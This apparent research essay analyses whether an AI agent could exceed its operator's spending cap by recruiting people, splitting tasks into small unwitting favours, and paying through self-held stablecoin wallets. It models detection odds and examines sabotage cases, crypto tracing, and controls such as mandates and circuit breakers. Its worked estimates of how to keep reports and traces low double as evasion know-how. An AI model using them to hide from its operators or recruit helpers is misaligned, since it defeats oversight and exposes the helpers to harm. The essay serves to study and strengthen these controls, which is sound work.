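The agent could try to get people's attention without paying them for it, by sending far more messages. Suppose a message costs a tenth of a cent, one person in 100 answers, and one in 100 of those who talk agrees to help. The agent sends 10,000 messages for 10 dollars and holds 100 conversations for another 10, so a helper costs 20 dollars. That is a fifth of the earlier price, but ten times as many people have now seen the request, so exposure limits this agent much more than money does.

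An AI's main advantage over a human recruiter is that its conversations cost less. Ten minutes of a canvasser's time costs about £23 at £140 an hour, or £2 at £12 an hour, against less than 10 pence for the AI. Greater skill at persuasion also saves some money, but mostly it reduces the number of refusals. If the agent becomes three times as persuasive, so that three people in 1,000 agree instead of one, the cost of finding a helper falls from 100 dollars to 33, and the number of people who refuse first falls from 999 to about 332. If one person in 1,000 raises an alarm that stops the agent, the same improvement raises its chance of finding a helper before that happens from 50 to 75 per cent.

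At 10 cents a conversation, the agent could talk to all 400 of the museum's past volunteers for 40 dollars. If 5 per cent of them would rent a server when asked, it would find 20 helpers at 2 dollars each. If it asked for a bank account instead, the share might be one in 1,000 or zero. The agent would then probably spend the 40 dollars without finding a helper, and 400 people would have heard the request.

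## Whether dividing a task among many helpers hides it

A request for a bank account is odd enough that any of the museum's 400 volunteers might mention it to someone. The agent could have asked each of them for much less. If it needs 200 dollars for a server, it can ask a hundred volunteers for two dollars each instead of asking one for the whole sum. Someone who gives two dollars to a museum project sees nothing strange, and none of the hundred can tell that their combined gifts have taken the agent past its cap.

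Dividing a task among many helpers is a problem for the premise that people notice, remember and talk. If a hundred people do the work of one, more people can talk about it, but each has less to tell. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, though we can work out what the answer depends on.

### The chance that somebody reports

Let *p* be the chance that one helper reports the request to someone who could act on it, such as the museum's director, and let *N* be the number of helpers. If they decide independently, they all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one report is

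1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one report is 4.9 per cent with 10 helpers, 39.4 per cent with 100 and 99.3 per cent with 1,000. It passes 50 per cent at 139 helpers. Unwitting helpers presumably report less often. If *p* is 0.01 per cent for them, the chance is 9.5 per cent with 1,000 helpers, and the agent could use about 6,900 before a report became more likely than not. Both values of *p* are assumptions.

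Dividing a task therefore makes a report less likely only if *p* falls by a larger factor than *N* rises. Suppose a volunteer asked for 200 dollars has a 1 per cent chance of telling the director. If the agent instead asks a hundred volunteers for two dollars each, and each volunteer has a 0.01 per cent chance of telling the director, the chance of a report is still about 1 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of a report rises to 9.5 per cent. Dividing the task helps the agent here only if fewer than one volunteer in 10,000 would report the request. That rate may be hard to reach, because some people report even harmless emails as spam out of habit.

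People who refuse can also report the request. If recruiting each helper for a risky favour involves 999 refusals, as assumed earlier, and one in 1,000 of the people who refuse reports the request, the chance of at least one report is 63 per cent with one helper and nearly 100 per cent with ten. Small favours get fewer refusals. If one person in 20 agrees, recruiting ten helpers involves about 190 refusals, and the chance of a report from those who refused falls to 17 per cent at the same reporting rate. Much of the agent's gain from asking for smaller favours comes from getting fewer refusals.

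### One report may reveal nothing

These figures count every report as a discovery. That is often reasonable for a helper who knows what the server is for and can tell the director. But a volunteer who complains about an email asking her for two dollars reveals only that request. The director might apologize to her and never learn that 99 other people paid.

Let *a* be the chance that a single report lets its recipient work out what the agent is doing. The chance of discovery is then 1 − (1 − *pa*)^*N*. If *p* is 0.5 per cent and *a* is 2 per cent, the chance of discovery with 1,000 helpers is 9.5 per cent, compared with 99.3 per cent if every report were enough.

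Several reports together may reveal something that no single report does. The last column below gives the chance that at least two people report, for cases where one complaint would seem insignificant but a second would lead the director to investigate.

| People who might report | Chance that each reports | At least one report | At least two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpers | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
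| 100 helpers | 0.5% | 39.4% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 helpers | 0.5% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| 1,000 unwitting helpers | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 999 people who refused | 0.1% | 63.2% | 26.4% |

If detection takes two reports rather than one, the chance of detection falls only slightly when 1,000 people each have a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting, but it falls much further for small groups and for unwitting helpers.

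Both reports also have to reach the same person. Suppose the 1,000 helpers live in ten towns, a hundred in each, and the police in each town don't share reports with the other towns. The chance that at least one force receives two reports is 61 per cent, compared with 96 per cent if they all share their records, even though the helpers are just as observant in both cases.

### Who could put the pieces together

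The museum is in the best position to discover the scheme because it runs the system that sent all hundred requests. If it keeps the agent's messages, the director can find the whole scheme in the sent mail. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares an agent that hires people for a crime to the planner in a heist film, who is sometimes the only character who knows the whole plan. Unlike a human planner, who can keep the plan in his head, an agent may leave much of it in writing with its operator. The researchers who trained ROME found its mining in records like these. But somebody has to read the records, and an AI that runs without an owner has no operator to do so.

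A marketplace can also compare requests that its workers see one at a time. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the 99 listings posted to RentAHuman through software channels came from only 28 identifiers, and that different accounts reused the same templates. They found this in a single download of public data, but a worker applying for one job could hardly have known it.

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven keyword rules for spotting abusive listings, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. This result overstates how well the rules would do on new listings, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 by hand. The rules also apply to each listing's text separately, so they would miss a harmless-looking part of a harmful task. A site has to compare listings with one another to catch a divided task.

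Payment firms might notice that many small jobs have the same payer, if they can trace the money. Helpers who know each other can compare requests, but strangers on a marketplace probably never meet.

### When people do not decide independently

The formula leaves out influences that the museum's volunteers share. They all read the same newsletter, for example, so they all become more likely to report if the director uses it to warn them about odd requests, and less likely to if she uses it to praise the agent's fund-raising.

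Suppose *p* is 1 per cent if the volunteers have been warned and zero if they haven't, with an even chance of each. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one report drops from 39 to 32 per cent for 100 helpers and from 99 to 50 per cent for 1,000. It stays at 50 per cent however many more helpers the agent adds, because if the first thousand believe the story, the next thousand will too. A large number of helpers therefore gives much weaker protection if the same lie can convince them all.

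Shared influences can also make reports easier to link, because they tend to arrive together. In the same example with 100 helpers, the chance of two or more reports rises from 9 to 13 per cent. A warning also tells the volunteers and whoever receives their reports what to look for.

### What real leaks suggest about the numbers

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* from real secrets comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long people could hide something like a faked moon landing. In his model each conspirator has a fixed chance *p* of leaking the secret in any year, and one leak exposes it. The chance of a leak in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as before, and the chance of exposure within *t* years is

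*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ).

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the PRISM surveillance programme at America's National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for *p*. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year, with 30,000 people involved over six years. The FBI case gave the highest, 245 in a million, with 500 people over six years.

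Grimes used the lowest value, to be generous to the conspirators. Even so, he found that a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. To keep that chance below 5 per cent for ten years, a conspiracy could have at most 1,257 members.

In the same model, a small group of helpers is far less likely to expose a secret. If a hundred people know it, the chance that it gets out within a year is 0.04 per cent at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 2.4 per cent at his highest. Grimes suggests that lasting conspiracies probably stay secret more because they have few members than because those members are unusually discreet.

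Grimes's rates are very uncertain. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the headcounts guesswork, since the PRISM figure includes everyone at the NSA, even janitors. If 300 people had known about PRISM instead of 30,000, the estimate of *p* would be a hundred times higher. Robbins also found an error in how Grimes handled groups that shrink over time. Some of Grimes's curves show the cumulative chance of exposure falling, which would require exposed secrets to become secret again. Robbins adds that the error barely affects the main conclusions, because the conspiracies in question would have collapsed before many members died. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, restated the model so that the risk adds up over time.

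All three secrets in Grimes's sample came out, which is a harder problem to fix. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so a sample of exposed ones may make leaks look more common than they are. Grimes accepts this possibility but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere outweigh it. The inflated headcounts make *p* too low, the choice of cases may make it too high, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

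The three cases are more useful as evidence of what happens after somebody notices. Hagen quotes the philosopher M Dentith, who observes that the men who exposed the conspiracies were not conspirators. They worked nearby and found out what was happening. For the museum's agent, *N* should therefore include people such as a clerk at the hosting company or a helper's husband. The cases also undermine the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for years. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public.

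Grimes also counts only people who know what they are hiding, so if an agent divides a task among unwitting helpers, the conspiracy, in his sense, may have no human members. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross argues that the familiar objection that somebody would have talked cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. That exception could cover an agent with one loyal volunteer, but not an agent that has to keep recruiting witting helpers.

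### The price of dividing a task

Suppose the agent needs ten different things done and the result is useless without all ten. If ten people each take one part and each independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). One volunteer who could do the whole job with the same reliability would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

The agent can pay for spare helpers. With two people on each part, each part succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole task 90 per cent, but doubling the helpers to 20 raises the chance of a report from 4.9 to 9.5 per cent at *p* = 0.5 per cent. If helpers deliver only half the time, which seems more realistic for strangers, ten helpers with one part each would complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. The agent would need seven people on each part for a better than 90 per cent chance of completing the task,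 and with 70 helpers the chance of a report is about 30 per cent.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the spares fail independently. If the instructions are wrong, both helpers assigned a part will get it wrong. Helpers who don't know the task's purpose are also less able to correct mistakes. A volunteer who knows that the museum wants complete voyages will notice that a page of the log is missing, while a stranger paid to type 20 pages will type them without noticing the gap.

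The two-dollar gifts avoid nearly all of these difficulties. Any hundred gifts will do, and if only 90 arrive, the agent still has 180 dollars. A task is easiest to divide when people's contributions are interchangeable, as with money or routine typing, and hardest when different parts have to fit together.

### People paid to commit sabotage

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe, whose organizers have hired many people over the internet, is the closest large-scale human parallel. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a February report by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank GLOBSEC, updates an earlier count to 151 incidents since early 2022. According to Radio Svoboda's *С 2022 года Кремль провёл в Европе больше 150 гибридных атак*, the researchers identified 172 perpetrators. About 95 per cent had no earlier formal ties to the Russian services,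 and only 58 per cent knew who was really directing them.

The rest were unwitting helpers only in a limited sense, because a man who sets fire to a warehouse knows he is committing a crime even if he doesn't know for whom. He keeps quiet to hide his own crime, unlike the museum volunteer, who has nothing to report. People who understood enough to refuse may be the most likely to talk.

Fires and explosions are hard to miss, so the campaign is a better test of whether incidents get linked than of whether they get noticed, and linking them was slow. The researchers count an incident only once they can confidently attribute it to Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). Sofokleous10.gr's *Ρωσία* (2026) reports that of the 41 incidents they added in February, 12 were recent and 29 were older ones they had not previously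 identified. Kinga Redlowska, a specialist in illicit finance quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), thinks Europe was relatively slow to recognize the incidents as one campaign.

In January 2025, fires at a village shop in Estonia and at Slava Ukraina, a restaurant in Tallinn, could have passed for unrelated crimes. Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?* reports that investigators traced both to a Moldovan man working for Russian military intelligence, who had burned the shop as a test. His cousin helped with the restaurant without knowing who the job was for. A court sentenced the organizer to six and a half years in prison that July. Investigators linked the fires within months, which was easier because one man had carried out both attacks.

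After a year of investigation, Poland's prime minister publicly blamed the Russian services for the 2024 fire that destroyed nearly 1,400 shops in a Warsaw shopping centre. A court convicted three men in October 2025, but the police had still not identified the person who set the fire when 24sata's *Otkriven ruski plan za Europu* described the case. In another operation in 2024, parcels caught fire at courier warehouses in three countries, and prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland later charged at least 20 people, The Moscow Times reports. So investigators can reconstruct a large operation divided among many people, though often only after it has caused damage.

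The campaign also supports the point that dividing a task has drawbacks. A recruit hired others to set fire to a London warehouse holding aid for Ukraine. One of them streamed the crime live and another left his DNA behind, according to Sega's *Руските диверсии в Европа стават все по-опасни*. The Russian handler then refused to pay because the recruits had gone ahead without his approval. 24sata reports that Poland's security service believes Russia has also used organized cells since 2024, with clearly divided roles and a preference for former soldiers and police officers. If so, the organizers seem to have found that amateurs who know little are a poor choice for complicated work.

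None of this gives a rate of detection. The ICCT count includes only incidents whose sponsor somebody identified, so it leaves out operations that stayed hidden and overrepresents failures of secrecy. Those failures include attacks that were carried out but whose sponsor was identified. In the first edition of the count, which ran to July 2025, the perpetrators had carried out 89 of 110 plots and the authorities had foiled 21, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*. Intelligence services also keep secret some of the plots they stop, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction.

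No one knows how large the hidden part is. German agencies recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while the ICCT count has 15 incidents in Germany over four years. Many of the 320 may not have been sabotage, since they include repeated sightings of unidentified drones. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) recorded 61 incidents across Europe in the last four months of 2025. The ICCT researchers found 12 in the second half of that year and the first weeks of 2026. Part of this gap must come from different definitions, but part also comes from how much evidence each institute requires before it blames Moscow.

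The arrests have not ended the campaign either. The IISS found 16 per cent more sabotage incidents in the year to September 2026 than in the year before. The organizer remains free to hire others when the people caught know little about him.

### Two women who said it was a prank

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. He died on the way to hospital. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, told the police that they thought they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show. They said that the men who hired them had paid them to play similar pranks on strangers in the weeks before.

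Prosecutors argued that the women knew what they were doing, but no court decided whether they did. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in March 2019, and she went home. Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in April and was free by May. How the law treats helpers who misunderstand a task is a separate question from whether anyone can detect the task.

If the women's account is true, the earlier pranks are the clearest example of a harmless piece of a task that reveals nothing about the plan. A stranger in a shopping centre who complained about a wet hand on his face would have reported only a nuisance. Even the two women, who knew more than anyone except the organizers, had nothing alarming to report until Kim was dead.

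The police then used footage from the airport's cameras to make the connection, and they arrested both women within three days. Four North Korean men whom they suspected of organizing the attack had flown out of Malaysia on the day of the killing. The secrecy was brief, but it lasted long enough for the attack to succeed and for these men to leave.

When someone dies in a crowded airport, investigators have a reason to collect the footage, trace everyone in it and ask who hired them. But when an agent receives a hundred gifts of two dollars, no harm prompts anyone to investigate. The director would probably add the gifts up only if she already routinely checks what the agent has received from other people.

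## Whether payments can be traced and stopped

If the museum's agent collects its hundred two-dollar gifts by card, the payment company has a record of every gift, even if no volunteer mentions hers. The agent leaves a similar trail when it pays helpers. Defenders of friction can therefore argue that payment firms will notice or block much that helpers never report. The usual reply is that an agent could pay in cryptocurrency, which people often describe as anonymous and impossible to stop. But agents mostly pay with stablecoins, tokens that fit that description poorly. Even so, the controls on these payments may do little to hold back an agent that pays people for ordinary work.

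### From the agent's funds to the helper's rent

Suppose the agent pays a student 25 dollars in a stablecoin to type out some pages. A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. Stablecoins circulate on blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep identical copies of. Each balance belongs to an address, a long string of characters, and only someone with the matching secret key can move it. A company can keep the student's key for her, or she can keep it herself in a self-held wallet, which regulators call "unhosted".

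The agent first needs tokens. If the museum buys them, it opens an account at a crypto exchange, a firm that swaps tokens for ordinary money. The exchange checks the museum's identity, records the purchase, and can refuse to serve it.

The agent then sends 25 tokens to the student's address. If both wallets are self-held, no firm handles the transfer, so nobody checks either party's identity. The ledger publicly records the amount, the time and both addresses. The company that issued the stablecoin may still be able to intervene. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, explains in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) that issuers can often bar an address from using their token or freeze the tokens it holds.

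If the student sells the tokens at a regulated exchange to pay her rent, the exchange must verify her identity, screen her against sanctions lists and report anything suspicious. It can also refuse the sale. Her bank has similar duties when the dollars arrive. If her landlord accepted stablecoins, she would need neither the exchange nor the bank. FATF knows of criminals who bought banned goods directly with stablecoins, but has little data on how often people spend them this way.

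Identity checks therefore happen mainly when people buy tokens with ordinary money or exchange them back. Every transfer in between is recorded, but without names, and the issuer can freeze the tokens if someone gives it a reason.

### Anonymous, pseudonymous, irreversible, unstoppable

A payment is anonymous if nobody can link it to a particular person. It is pseudonymous if it carries a label, such as an address, that somebody may later link to a name. It is irreversible if the payer cannot get the money back, and unstoppable if nobody can block it or freeze the money afterwards. Payment methods differ in which of these properties they combine.

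| Way of paying | What identifies the parties | Can the payer reverse it? | Can anyone stop or freeze it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Nothing | No | Only by seizing the notes |
| Card | Names, in the firms' records | Often, by disputing the charge | Yes, the bank or card company |
| Bitcoin between self-held wallets | Addresses | No | Rarely, though an exchange can refuse to buy the coins |
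| Dollar stablecoin between self-held wallets | Addresses | No | Usually, the issuer |

An agent may be unable to reverse a stablecoin payment that the issuer can still freeze. An agent that wants to hide its payments needs different things from one that wants to protect them from interference. Banknotes would help with hiding payments, but the agent would need to find a person to carry them.

Irreversible payments can help an agent reassure honest helpers, but they also make it harder to punish dishonest ones or undo mistakes. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a position paper by Marino and Juels (2025, since updated), mentions an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. In another of the paper's examples, an attacker tricked an agent into sending $100,000 in cryptocurrency. If the student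 takes her 25 tokens and never types a page, the museum's agent cannot dispute the charge as a card customer could.

### What a public ledger reveals

Anyone can create an address without giving a name, but everything the address sends or receives is public. Suppose the museum's agent pays 40 helpers 25 dollars each from a single address. Anyone who looks up that address will see 40 payments totaling 1,000 dollars, but no names.

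Exchanges that verify their customers may have some of the helpers' names on file. If each of the 40 helpers has an independent one-in-five chance of selling her tokens at such an exchange, exchanges will be able to identify eight of them on average. The chance that they can identify at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. An investigator with legal authority to request the name could start with that person.

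The ledger can therefore undo part of what the agent gains by dividing a task. Forty helpers who have never met may each know of only one payment, but the ledger lists all 40 together. This works only if the payments share an address or analysts can tell that one party controls several addresses, and if somebody has a reason to look. Even then, finding a helper may not reveal who paid her, since the student may know only that an address paid her for typing. If the museum bought the tokens, the exchange that sold them can identify it as the buyer. If the tokens came from somewhere else, investigators may find only an address.

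Marino and Juels add that AI poses its own difficulty, because the ledger does not show whether a person or a program controls an address. Investigators could reconstruct all 40 payments without learning that an agent was involved, and would then have no particular reason to contact whoever runs it.

### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Marino and Juels argue more broadly that cryptocurrency gives agents three routes to harm that ordinary money does not. "Autonomy" means that there is no bank in the middle to halt or reverse a payment. "Anonymity" means that pseudonyms make it hard to tell which agent did something. "Automaticity" concerns smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it when a set condition is met. In their running example, a person tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as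 a smart contract. Nobody can easily delete the contract, so it may keep collecting from victims after the agent is gone.

Automatic payment matters most when an agent relies on people, because a helper may doubt that software will pay her. If the agent first puts the money into a smart contract, she can see that it is there and that the agent cannot withdraw it while she works. Marino and Juels think this could attract criminals, who cannot sue a partner for cheating them, and honest suppliers who never learn that an agent is buying.

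A smart contract cannot always verify that a job is done. It can easily confirm that a token has moved on the same ledger, but not that the student copied a captain's handwriting correctly. A person or another program must report that, and the report may be mistaken or dishonest. For ordinary jobs, RentAHuman's escrow already reassures workers much as a smart contract would. The smart contract mainly removes the company that could reject the job, which matters more for work a company would reject.

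Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about wallets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, their survey of research on both technologies, describes it as a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and survive on its own. They point out that "autonomous" means acting on one's own perception and learning when applied to AI, but resisting tampering and shutdown when applied to smart contracts. A wallet gives an agent neither quality. It lets the agent pay without a person approving each payment, which banks and card companies can also let programs do.

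On this view, the museum can switch off its agent immediately, however many tokens are in the wallet, because it controls the computer the agent runs on. But what the agent has already arranged may continue. A server it has paid for runs until the end of the month, and a smart contract with money in it can still pay a helper who finishes the job next week. Stopping the agent therefore may not stop the people it has hired.

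The survey's point depends on somebody controlling the servers. Marino and Juels describe a partnership that lets developers run agents on a decentralized network of protected hardware, which could mean that no single operator can shut an agent down. Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for systems that cannot be shut down, whether somebody built them that way or they escaped and copied themselves. They report that models have copied themselves on a single machine. Their evidence on copying to outside servers comes from RepliBench, described earlier, in which older models struggled with identity checks. Allen and colleagues consider it an open research question how anyone would detect and shut down such an agent on infrastructure that no single party controls.

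The paper and the survey agree that control remains with the exchanges where people swap tokens for ordinary money, and with the stablecoin issuers that can freeze balances. Marino and Juels acknowledge that these controls weaken their case, and note that the operators of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, have rolled back the ledger at least once. Both works also suggest spending limits for agents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because Ari Juels co-wrote the paper and co-edited the survey. They differ mainly in emphasis. Marino and Juels would treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, since tokens can buy so many other things, while the survey's distinction suggests asking first who can turn the agent off.

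### How much criminal money do the controls catch?

Criminals have tested payment controls for far longer than AI agents have, so their record is the best available guide. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchains, estimates that illicit crypto transactions totalled 154 billion dollars in 2025, of which 84 per cent, or about 129 billion, was in stablecoins. Such companies decide which addresses belong to criminals and add up the money that reaches them. The estimate rises when they identify more addresses, and it leaves out crimes whose proceeds never reach an address they have labelled. FATF, which cites the figures, warns that analysis companies classify activity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. It could not produce a reliable figure for transfers between self-held wallets because the companies' data disagreed too much.

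In the largest crypto theft on record, investigators could trace the money but could not get most of it back. North Korean hackers stole 1.46 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and, according to FATF, moved it through more than 125,000 wallets. By that June the authorities had recovered only 3.8 per cent, about 55 million dollars. *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*, published by the compliance consultancy Comsure, reproduces the 2025 FATF announcement that gives this figure. An agent might be much less successful at laundering money than these hackers, who were experts working for a government. But the stolen money was also conspicuous, and some of the world's best investigators were looking for it.

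A stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet quickly and completely. In a July update on how countries apply its standards, FATF (2026) describes how one issuer froze more than 29 million dollars in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group. Authorities believe the group laundered at least 4 billion dollars between August 2021 and January 2025, so the freeze amounted to less than 1 per cent of that. The group then launched its own stablecoin, which it advertised as immune to freezing. FATF treats the new coin as a direct response to the freeze, which suggests that the freeze hurt the group, but also that issuers' cooperation protects only against people who hold those issuers' tokens.

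Criminals also depend on money mules, people who pass on criminal funds, usually through their own bank accounts. Some mules don't understand what they are doing. Nobody knows how many there are. In a 2023 campaign across 26 countries, coordinated by the EU police agency Europol, police identified 10,759. That count depends heavily on how hard the police looked, but it shows that thousands of people will let strangers use their accounts. The museum's agent would need such a person if it wanted somewhere to put its earnings.

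By the usual estimates, which are old, the authorities intercept very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime concluded in 2011 that they seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of the money that criminals launder through the financial system, probably around 0.2 per cent. Europol later estimated that EU countries had frozen about 2 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014, and permanently confiscated about 1 per cent. Researchers calculate such percentages by dividing the value of recorded seizures by an estimate of all criminal proceeds. The estimate of proceeds is by far the less reliable number, because criminals do not disclose their income.

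The low interception rates are strong evidence that payment controls are not a hard barrier. If controls took 1 per cent of what an agent paid its helpers, the agent would face a tiny extra cost and no real limit. The rates are weaker evidence about how much friction the controls add, because seizure statistics don't show how likely a firm is to notice a payment or turn a customer away, what criminals pay professional launderers, or how many people decide that the risk isn't worth it.

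### What the rules cover

The international standards place duties mainly on firms. The Travel Rule, for instance, requires crypto firms to collect information about the sender and recipient of a transfer and pass it on with the payment. By July 2026, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered a FATF question (83 per cent) had passed laws to apply the rule, up from 73 per cent a year before. But 55 of the 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under those laws. All these figures come from governments' reports about themselves.

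In the European Union, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires authorization for stablecoin issuers and for firms that exchange or store tokens. Those firms must check their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have also required exchanges to check whether a customer controls a self-held wallet when the customer moves more than 1,000 euros between the exchange and that wallet. FATF reports that issuers in Japan must identify customers when they issue or redeem tokens, and must take steps such as restricting transfers they can link to suspected crime. The US GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order.

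These rules give the authorities more places to intervene, but they apply much less directly when one person pays another from a self-held wallet. No firm handles the payment, so nobody has a duty to check identities or report it. FATF calls this a structural gap, and 58 of 66 jurisdictions in its survey rated such transfers as high risk.

The rules' purpose also only partly matches the museum's. They are meant to catch stolen money, drug money, sanctioned people and the financing of terrorism. The student's 25 dollars came lawfully from the museum and paid for lawful work, so an exchange could follow every rule and have no reason to object, even if the student's typing allowed the agent to continue past its cap.

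### Tying a payment to somebody's permission

The museum can do more before any money leaves. It can use, for example, the single-use payment token in OpenAI's specification, described earlier, or the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced with a group of payment companies in 2025. Marino and Juels mention AP2 as part of a growing financial infrastructure for agents. Under AP2, the buyer digitally signs a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy. The seller and the payment firm can check the signature, and all three have a record of who gave permission.

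Software can impose similar limits on a crypto wallet. Allen and colleagues suggest caps on spending and transaction rates, and circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending looks abnormal. If the museum's agent normally pays two people a week and one morning pays 40, a circuit breaker can stop the forty-first payment before anyone at the museum is awake. Marino and Juels propose wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's. They also want researchers to study how an agent might deceive people into approving payments without much thought.

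Limits like these matter more on a blockchain than at a bank. Allen and colleagues point out that on-chain payments are final and no operator can reverse a fraudulent one. A bad reputation can't prevent the first loss because it forms only afterward.

None of these methods covers a wallet that the museum doesn't know about. This is a practical problem, since Marino and Juels describe an agent, Terminal of Truths, that received a wallet containing a joke token and promoted the token until its value passed a million dollars. A mandate shows that somebody approved a purchase, but not that she understood it. The director could sign for "typing services, 25 dollars" without realizing that the agent had moved the rest of its work outside the cap.

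Better payment systems could also let an agent act without a human helper. A standard called x402 lets a website charge a program and receive payment immediately, nearly always in stablecoins. If a hosting company accepted these payments without requiring identification, the museum's agent could rent a server itself. The museum's spending limit would still apply, but only the agent's permissions would enforce a ban on renting servers, because no volunteer would be there to question the request.

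### When would a helper have to explain herself?

The best argument on the friction side is that helpers have to spend the money in their ordinary lives. A student, for example, needs dollars for her rent, which she pays from a bank account in her own name. An exchange, her bank or the tax office may eventually ask where the money came from, however obscure the payment was on the ledger.

FATF describes a case from India that supports this. An Indian crypto exchange noticed a group of customers who logged in from Southeast Asia, received stablecoins, sold them immediately for rupees and did nothing else. Several used the same device. The 21 customers whom staff managed to reach said they worked in jobs such as construction and restaurants. India's financial intelligence unit concluded that people working in scam centres, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were sending wages home through an unlicensed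 payment company. The shared locations of 241 users lay in or around the centres. The authorities blocked the company in India.

Paying many workers separately did not hide the scheme. Each worker's wages might have looked unremarkable alone, but the exchange found the pattern by comparing customers. An exchange could notice the same kind of pattern if forty people each received exactly 25 dollars in cryptocurrency from one address and sold it the same day.

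Small payments can also be noticed. FATF reports that in early 2025 a crypto firm in France flagged a customer who had sent small, frequent payments to one outside wallet. Software showed that the wallet was directly linked to addresses connected with terrorist financing, and the firm informed the authorities.

Both cases depended on warning signs that the museum's agent might not produce. The French wallet was linked to addresses already under suspicion. The Indian customers repeated the same odd behaviour and logged in from a region known for scam centres. An exchange would have very little reason to suspect a student in Leeds who sells 25 dollars' worth of tokens once, from an address nobody has reported. Governments also chose these cases to illustrate good practice, so the cases do not show how many similar patterns exchanges miss.

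Even if the exchange asked the student about her income, she could truthfully say that she typed out ships' logs for a museum project, and she may have the emails to prove it. Such questions deter people who have no innocent answer. An agent paying for lawful work gains almost nothing from anonymity, because it could pay by bank transfer, with everyone named, and meet no more resistance. Anonymity helps an agent much more when it wants forged papers or stolen passwords. In those cases, the helper's need to convert and explain the money is a real obstacle, though the interception figures suggest that many people overcome it.

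When a helper pays, the agent makes no payment. The volunteer who rented a server used her own card, and her bank saw a customer buying something legal with her own money.

Her position would be much weaker if she let the agent keep its earnings in her bank account. She would pass the identity check when she opened it, but the bank would continue to monitor the account. If a retired teacher starts receiving money from hundreds of strangers and spending it on computing, the bank may well call her. She might not be able to explain the payments, since the agent arranged them. The bank could then freeze or close the account, and the agent would lose access to the money.

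## Whether the law deters the people who help

A bank that freezes the volunteer's account acts after she has helped. The friction argument claims that the law does more, because fear of prison or a lawsuit will lead many people to refuse in the first place. The law has to deter these people rather than the AI agent, which is not a legal person. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that in England and Wales nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so the law has to find a person or company to hold responsible for it.

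The law could hold several parties responsible, including the helper, the user who set the agent going, the developer who built it, or a firm in between, such as a marketplace. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Washington panel that "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". But unlike a helper, who can turn down the job, a company can only supervise its agent.

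Much of the help that gets an agent past its cap is legal, like the volunteer's server. Lending a login is riskier. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly enable unauthorized access to a computer. A librarian who lends the museum's agent her university login may commit that offence if she knows the university forbids it, but not if she honestly believes it is allowed.

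### When the planner is software

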